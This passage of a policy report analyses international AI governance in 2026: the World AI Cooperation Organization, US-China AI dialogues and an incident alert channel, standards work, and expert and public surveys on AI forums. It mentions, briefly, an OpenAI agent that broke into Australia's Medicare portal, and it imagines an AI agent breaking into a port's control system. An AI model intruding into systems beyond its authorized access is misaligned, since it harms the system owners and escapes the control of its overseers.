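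### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, along with a 13-point plan for governing AI. WAICO failed to win formal approval at that year's Shanghai conference, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. President Xi Jinping promoted it again that autumn at the Asia-Pacific summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' session.

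The 29 countries that signed WAICO's founding agreement in mid-July 2026 included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Serbia and Cuba. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more that signed at the end of the month: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. The agreement therefore has at least 37 signatories.

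The World AI Cooperation Organization will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, and its members undertake to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its stated aims are broad, but Chinese officials have emphasised helping poorer countries get access to AI and build their own skills. None of the aims involves inspecting companies or approving models.

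Guey and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, used their scores for 15 institutions and agreements to place WAICO among the others a month before the signing. They rated the emphasis on each principle at 0, 0.5 or 1 and then calculated

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

A text that gave full weight to the first three principles and half weight to the other two would score 3 − 1 = 2. WAICO scored 2, the EU's AI Act −2 and the UN's new bodies 0. Guey and colleagues also rated how open each one was to new members. Only WAICO and the Chinese policy initiative that preceded it were open to every state and also emphasized sovereignty and development.

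Guey and colleagues interpret WAICO through competitive regime creation, a concept from the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane. Governments that dislike the rules of existing institutions sometimes build a new one to contest those rules, instead of only arguing from inside. Guey and colleagues think WAICO could compete with Western-led clubs or complement the UN. They find a third role most likely, in which developing countries use WAICO to agree on a common position before taking it to larger forums.

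The gap is real, but the formula exaggerates it. The formula subtracts safety from development as if more of one meant less of the other, although China's action plan lists both among its principles. An institution that gave full weight to all five principles would score 1 and appear to lean towards the Chinese side, while one that ignored all five would get the same score as the UN.

Guey and colleagues also made three predictions that readers can now check against the list of signatories. They expected members to be mostly developing countries outside the Western-led bodies, which seems correct. They expected no political test for entry, and a membership that includes both Brazil and Iran is consistent with that. They also expected little overlap with GPAI. Brazil and Serbia belong to both, but most of the other signatories named in news reports are not GPAI members.

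Membership overlaps more elsewhere, though. Georgia has signed both the Framework Convention and the WAICO agreement. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and WAICO in July. Some participants in the July discussion feared that Pax Silica and WAICO would strengthen the impression of two rival camps, but governments like Kazakhstan's evidently see no need to choose between them.

### The Chinese case and its critics

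Xi presented WAICO as an answer to developing countries (the "Global South") that want a larger role in AI. Guterres told the Shanghai conference that every nation needs a seat at the table and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had announced in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Chinese commentary summarised in *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* contrasts WAICO's open, development-led approach with American export controls on chips.

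This argument will appeal to a country that has no data centre, no vote in the G7 and no part in the main discussions on AI governance.

Participants in the July discussion were less impressed and saw WAICO as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They also said it had no Western members and few African ones. If MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's count is right, they were wrong about Africa, because ten of the 29 founders are African. Three more African countries signed the following week.

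The complaint about commitments is stronger. In June, Guey and colleagues gave WAICO one out of five for institutional development, on a scale that covers a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. WAICO has since gained a founding agreement and members. Xinhua's accounts of the signing include no budget or voting rules, so it is still unclear who will pay or whether China could outvote or overrule the other members.

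In November Xi promised $20 million from China for cooperation among Asia-Pacific economies, according to Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). The money is for APEC, not WAICO, and covers subjects such as clean energy as well as digital technology.

Participants in the July discussion also suggested that China had done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing open models than by diplomacy. A hospital in Tanzania can already download a Chinese model without help from WAICO. WAICO would have to offer something the hospital lacks, such as computing time, trained staff or good medical data in Swahili.

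### Does technical work survive the rivalry?

Diplomats sometimes distinguish "high politics", such as weapons and security, from "low politics", such as technical standards. Many hope that governments can keep cooperating on low politics even while they disagree about high politics.

SC 42 offers some support for this. Between August 2024 and April 2026, the United States and China fought over tariffs and chips, but both kept their seats on the committee, which published 14 more standards. This is evidence that the work continued, but not that the two countries agreed, because the count doesn't include how the American and Chinese bodies voted on each standard.

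Most of that work also covered fairly uncontroversial subjects. Participants in the July discussion warned that countries may split over standards for AI agents. Such a standard might specify how an agent identifies itself to a website or how its owner can stop it. If American and Chinese agents followed different standards, a bank in Jakarta that dealt with both would need to support two systems, and each country's companies would have a reason to promote their own standard.

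American and Chinese members of the UN Panel have also published a joint report, even though the United States voted against their appointment. The International AI Safety Report may have had more direct influence on China. According to participants in the July discussion, its three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law and shape how officials there track risks. This is a good sign, but a limited one, because two governments can use the same categories and still disagree about which models are too dangerous to release. The participants also disagreed about how seriously Chinese policymakers take catastrophic risk.

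Model testing does not fit the hopeful account, because it is as technical as standards work and yet China is not a member of the Network. The American member says it takes part partly to counter authoritarian influence. Tests can reveal what a rival's best models can do, which governments regard as a security matter. Cooperation therefore seems to depend less on whether a subject is technical than on whether either side would lose an advantage by cooperating.

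### The talks of late 2026

The two governments have also started talking directly. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and Fudan University (2026) judged that the summit had helped make dialogue on AI more pragmatic. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford's DigiChina, noted that both sides had been easing trade restrictions, with the United States relaxing controls on some AI chips and China suspending its controls on rare earth exports until November.

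On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries warn each other about AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the negotiators kept chip controls out of the talks. This was sensible, because neither side was likely to make concessions on chips in exchange for a warning system.

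Five days later the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, not only for systems smarter than people. The White House said both countries had agreed to use the term (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). But China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the Chinese wording beside the American, and the two texts are otherwise nearly identical.

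Bessent then said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The next round was due in November, but there seems to be no public account of it.

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The meeting was still friendly, but the disputes over chips and export controls remained (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

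After the meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the understanding President Biden reached with Xi in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. It is also vague, because a commander who approves a list of a thousand targets chosen by software is "involved" even if she has looked at none of them. In the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, but the account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

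The talks show that the two governments can discuss AI safety in the same week that they argue over chips. Military AI is a central national security issue, and that did not prevent discussion either. But neither government has had to give anything up so far. Describing how a laboratory tests its models carries little risk, whereas sharing the results for an unreleased model could help a competitor.

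### A warning that somebody has to send

The alert channel is the most practical result of these talks because it could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an American company's AI agent broke into the control system of a Chinese port, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect American intelligence. A quick message explaining that the agent belonged to a company and how to block it could prevent retaliation.

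Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The United States also has to know about an incident before it can warn China. A hotline between governments would not have shortened OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach. The United States would need a rule requiring its developers to report such incidents quickly, which does not fit easily with its preference for voluntary measures.

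Incidents involving open-weight models are even harder to handle. If criminals download a Chinese model and use it to attack an American hospital, neither the developer nor the Chinese government may know. Bessent has complained about Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, but the channel could help only after the victim's country had reported the attack. The two governments would then need a way to pass on technical details and ask the developer for help.

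A government may also choose not to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China had declined a call between the two defence ministers. A channel run by technical staff who speak regularly about small incidents would probably be more reliable than one that officials use only in a crisis.

### Can a coalition set rules for both?

The EU is the best test of the coalition view, because the Commission can now enforce the AI Act against foreign developers. American companies already cite EU law in their Hiroshima reports. A Chinese developer that offers a paid service in the EU faces the same obligations, even though its government did not help write them.

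However, a company can keep a separate version for Europe or stay out of the market. Users can also run a downloaded model on their own computers, where a restriction on sales has little effect. The coalition has the most influence over companies that want to sell a service in a large, wealthy market, so a group of small countries could not count on the same results.

Dependence on foreign models weakens coalitions too. After the American government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models, according to Tanner and colleagues. A government worried about losing access may hesitate to fine the company that provides it. Where American models are less available or affordable, some firms are turning to Chinese models or using both. This gives their governments somewhat more freedom, provided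 those governments can also check the Chinese models.

### What would count as success

The results below would be better evidence that the forums work despite the rivalry than more meetings and signatures, which would show little. Outsiders could check most of these results by the end of 2027.

| Area | Success | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Alert channel | One government warns the other within days of a real incident and gets a useful reply | A successful test call |
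| Standards | SC 42 approves a standard for AI agents, with the American and Chinese bodies both in favour | More standards on terminology |
| Testing | A Chinese institute and a member of the Network test the same model and can explain any difference in their scores | Separate statements in favour of testing |
| Military AI | Both governments define human involvement in their published military policies | Another statement at a summit |
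| WAICO | It publishes its budget and voting rules, and delivers computing time or training that members asked for | More signatories |
| Coalition rules | American and Chinese developers apply safeguards required in the EU to their customers elsewhere | A separate version for Europe |

The joint test would be the easiest to arrange, because the institutes could test an open-weight model without revealing anything about an unreleased system. Singapore has led much of the Network's joint testing and would be a natural partner for the Chinese academy. If the two got different scores, they could compare settings and transcripts, as the American, British and Singaporean teams did in 2024.

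In June 2026 Trump ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which gives the United States a convenient place to start on military AI. The updated directive could state what a human has to know and decide before an attack, and China could publish an equivalent rule. Neither country could easily verify that the other was following its rule, but officers on both sides would at least have a written standard for their training.

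The alert channel will be the hardest to judge, because both governments will want to keep most messages secret. They could still publish the number of alerts each year and the average reply time. Researchers could compare those figures with the incidents that companies disclose. If companies reported several serious cross-border breaches in a year when the channel carried no messages, either the threshold for sending an alert would be too high or officials would not be using the channel.

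## What expert surveys say, and how far to trust them

Most published opinions about AI forums come from people who chose to write a paper or attend a meeting, so even good arguments among them do not show what experts as a group believe. Surveys can show this if readers separate forecasts of what will happen from judgements of what would work. For example, an expert may think a treaty with inspectors is the best way to control dangerous models and still expect governments never to sign one.

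### Forecasts of fragmented rules

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank with its own membership, surveyed foreign policy experts from 30 April to 16 June 2026. It received 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports the results, most of which are forecasts for 2035.

CFR asked respondents to place international AI governance on a scale between fully coherent and fully fragmented. Brandt and Segal report the answers as scores from 0 (fully fragmented) to 100 (fully coherent). The mean was 32 and the median 29. More than 80% of the scores were below 50, and 52% were below 30.

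That is broad agreement, but CFR defined full coherence as all major countries following common, enforced rules. People who prefer a network of forums do not want a single set of rules, so they could expect little coherence and still think the forums are doing well. CFR did not ask respondents to rate any existing forums.

Respondents also chose what would most likely have driven a binding multilateral framework if one emerged by 2035. The most common answer was an agreement between the United States and China, and the other options included the EU, a UN-led process and a coalition of developing countries. The question was conditional, so even respondents who saw almost no chance of a binding framework had to pick an answer. The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, includes a separate question on how likely a treaty with verification is, but Brandt and Segal do not discuss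 the answers.

More than 70% of the respondents thought a binding treaty or a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. For a treaty, this is true almost by definition. The answer about accidents is more informative, but it also concerns what an event would do, not how likely it is. In a shorter article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal wrote that these respondents saw an accident as "the most likely trigger for change", but CFR had not asked them which trigger was most likely.

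*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from the same weeks, does give odds for an accident. The median expert saw a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. If such an event happened, the experts saw a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying the two gives about a 31% chance by 2035. This figure is rough, since CFR's respondents may have had smaller accidents in mind, but it suggests that governments should not count on a disaster to bring them together.

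An accident may not make AI rules more international. Three days after CFR's survey closed, an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, and Australia responded by planning its own law. The breach was too minor to be a fair test, but it shows that an incident can lead to stricter national rules without international ones.

### Who answered the CFR survey

CFR recruited respondents by email from its own members and from a group of foreign policy institutes in other countries. Of the 232 people who gave details about themselves, 84% were in North America and 5% in Europe. Sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and North Africa, and South and Southeast Asia each had at most two respondents (less than 1%). The survey is therefore very weak evidence of what experts in most of the world expect.

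The respondents also skewed old. Of the 231 who gave their age, 41% were 65 or older and 1% were under 35. One of the main results varied widely with age. Overall, 54% expected the ability to build frontier AI to spread to dozens of countries and companies, while 46% expected a few to keep it. Only 32% of those aged 65 or older expected a few to keep it, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 61% of those aged 35 to 49. Without the oldest group, a majority of about 57% would have expected this.

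The forecast of fragmented governance is more reliable. Brandt and Segal don't break it down by age, but even if everyone aged 65 or older had a coherence score below 50, about two-thirds of the younger respondents must also have had one for the total to pass 80%. The same check isn't possible for region because there were too few respondents outside North America.

Respondents also rated themselves as more familiar with international relations (73% chose four or five out of five) than with technical developments in AI (39%). This is a reason to trust their views on treaties more than their views on who will be able to build frontier models.

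### Nineteen Europeans rate the forums

Only one published study seems to have asked experts to rate the forums against each other. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used a version of the Delphi method, in which researchers question a panel anonymously in several rounds and usually let members revise their answers after seeing the others'. They invited 203 experts on European AI policy, and 29 took part.

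In the second round, in May and June 2024, 19 of them rated how important five kinds of forum "could be" for global cooperation, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important).

| Kind of forum | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation on standards, such as ISO/IEC | 3.63 | 1.26 |
| Agreements and treaties, such as those of the Council of Europe, OECD, GPAI and Hiroshima Process | 3.58 | 1.30 |
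| A new scientific body | 3.42 | 1.57 |
| A network of AI safety institutes | 3.37 | 1.30 |
| Wide cooperation through the UN | 2.79 | 1.08 |

The top four are practically tied. If two people had given the network of institutes a 5 instead of a 2, it would have come first. The UN's low score is a clearer result, and Ojanen and colleagues connect it to doubts about whether the UN system is fast and effective enough. Still, a survey of 19 people isn't conclusive, and only one of them came from industry.

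Some of the categories are also too broad. One combines the Council of Europe's treaty with the voluntary texts of the OECD and the G7, so the scores cannot show whether experts prefer binding agreements. The "scientific body" could mean a panel like the IPCC or a joint research laboratory like CERN, which may be why opinions on it varied most.

The experts were also rating their hopes for the forums more than the forums' performance. Governments had announced the Network only a week before the round opened, and had not yet created the UN Panel or opened the Framework Convention for signature. The experts rated the forums only once, so this part of the study was in effect an ordinary survey.

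Its most useful result may be one from the first round that separates what experts want from what they expect. 86% of the experts called robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade desirable, but only about 28% thought it likely. Someone who saw only the second figure might wrongly conclude that experts had lost interest in international rules.

In the second round, 80% disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice. This is compatible with the panel putting ISO/IEC first, because an expert can want countries to use the same technical methods and still want legislators to decide what companies must do.

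### Larger panels, different questions

The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports a survey in which 229 people answered at least one question in late 2023. They judged how well five hypothetical systems would govern AI that matches or exceeds human abilities on new problems. Between 41% and 51% rated each system's effectiveness high or very high.

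The ratings differed more at the low end of the scale. About 36% expected little from a plan to put the most powerful chips in a few internationally supervised computing centres, compared with about 20% for a body of governments, companies and others that would use narrow AI systems to monitor compliance. Participants were at least judging what would work, but they rated each of the five ideas separately, and none of the five was an existing forum. Nearly as many favoured a decentralised AI that nobody owns (45%) as a UN agency (47%).

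*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger Delphi study, with 272 experts and three rounds in late 2025. For most of the 24 risks, the experts assigned the greatest responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors", a category that combined governments, regulators and standards bodies. The study therefore cannot show whether experts would rather rely on SC 42 or on a treaty.

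The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities within five years at 21.5% if governments and companies carried on as before, and at 12% if they took "pragmatic" measures. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left those measures undefined. One expert may have pictured company audits and another an international inspectorate, so the lower estimate is not evidence that either would work.

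### Officials behind closed doors

Officials who work in these forums rarely criticise them in public. They may speak more freely at the Forum for Cooperation on AI, which the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) founded in 2019. It brings together senior officials from Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, along with people from companies, universities and civil society. It had held 29 dialogues by March 2026.

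The session on 17 October 2023 came closest to a vote on the forums. Participants ranked the areas where countries most needed to cooperate and discussed which initiatives, if any, looked most promising. Brookings describes the exercise in its list of dialogues but does not include the ranking. The results would be dated anyway, because the session took place before the G7 published its Hiroshima code and before the Network or the UN Panel existed.

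The dialogues follow the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The published summaries are good evidence that an argument is circulating among people close to the negotiations, but poor evidence of how many people accept it. In their summary of the July 2026 dialogue, Tanner and colleagues wrote that participants "agreed" that American involvement would improve any multilateral forum's chances. Everyone may have said so, or a few may have said so and nobody objected. One speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate other institutions, like the conductor of an orchestra. Readers cannot tell whether the speaker was a diplomat with years of UN experience or a company lobbyist.

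The hosts also choose the guests and topics and write the summaries. In May 2024 they presented their own comparison between a network of forums and a new central body, and they later published a report in favour of distributed governance. The participants may well have agreed with them, but all seven governments belong to the Network, and none is Chinese or African. Such a group probably views forums with restricted membership more favourably than the governments excluded from them do.

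Brookings and CEPS could make the dialogues much more useful by holding an anonymous vote at the end of each one and publishing separate totals for officials, companies and others. This would not break the rule, because nobody outside the room would learn how any one person voted.

### What the public wants from a global agreement

Public opinion looks quite different, at least on the UN. Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, surveyed 45,135 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China between June and August 2024. Each person compared pairs of imaginary agreements whose features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. The agreements covered 40, 80, 120 or 160 countries and were written by the UN, the EU, the United States, China, or India and Brazil together. They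 also varied in enforcement and subject.

People's strongest preference was for wide membership. They also favored the UN as lead author and preferred some enforcement to none. The European experts, surveyed at about the same time, ranked the UN last.

The two results are compatible, because the experts were judging how important the UN could be and the public was choosing what it would like. The public also wasn't told how long the hypothetical agreements would take to negotiate. If people had read that 160 countries would need six years to agree and 40 countries only two, some might have chosen the smaller group.

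People also could not choose to leave AI to national governments. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) did offer that choice, to 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Overall, they slightly preferred international rules to national ones. Whether a proposal put safety or innovation first changed the chance that people would choose it by 12 percentage points, about four times the effect of whether it was international.

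People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom favoured international rules. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. CFR's experts most often named an agreement between the United States and China as the route to binding rules, but supporters of such an agreement cannot assume that public pressure will help them, even in the United States.

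### A survey that could settle more

A better survey would ask the same experts for a forecast and a judgement about each forum. For the Framework Convention, researchers could ask how likely it is to enter into force by the end of 2027 and, if it does, how many parties will change a law because of it within two years. For the Network, they could ask how likely it is to publish guidance on testing agents by a given date, and whether regulators would use it.

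The Forecasting Research Institute already asks questions this precisely. The median expert in its survey gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count as such a restriction because the models had already been released. Strict definitions like this let researchers check which forecasts were right, which would be hard with a score of 32 for "coherence". But an accurate forecast of a restriction would not show whether the restriction made anyone safer.

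The choice of experts matters as much as the questions. Researchers should recruit similar numbers from each region and include people who have to use what the forums produce, such as regulators, auditors and people who buy AI systems for hospitals. A Kenyan regulator who has tried to apply the Network's guidance, for example, probably knows something about it that a retired diplomat in Washington does not.
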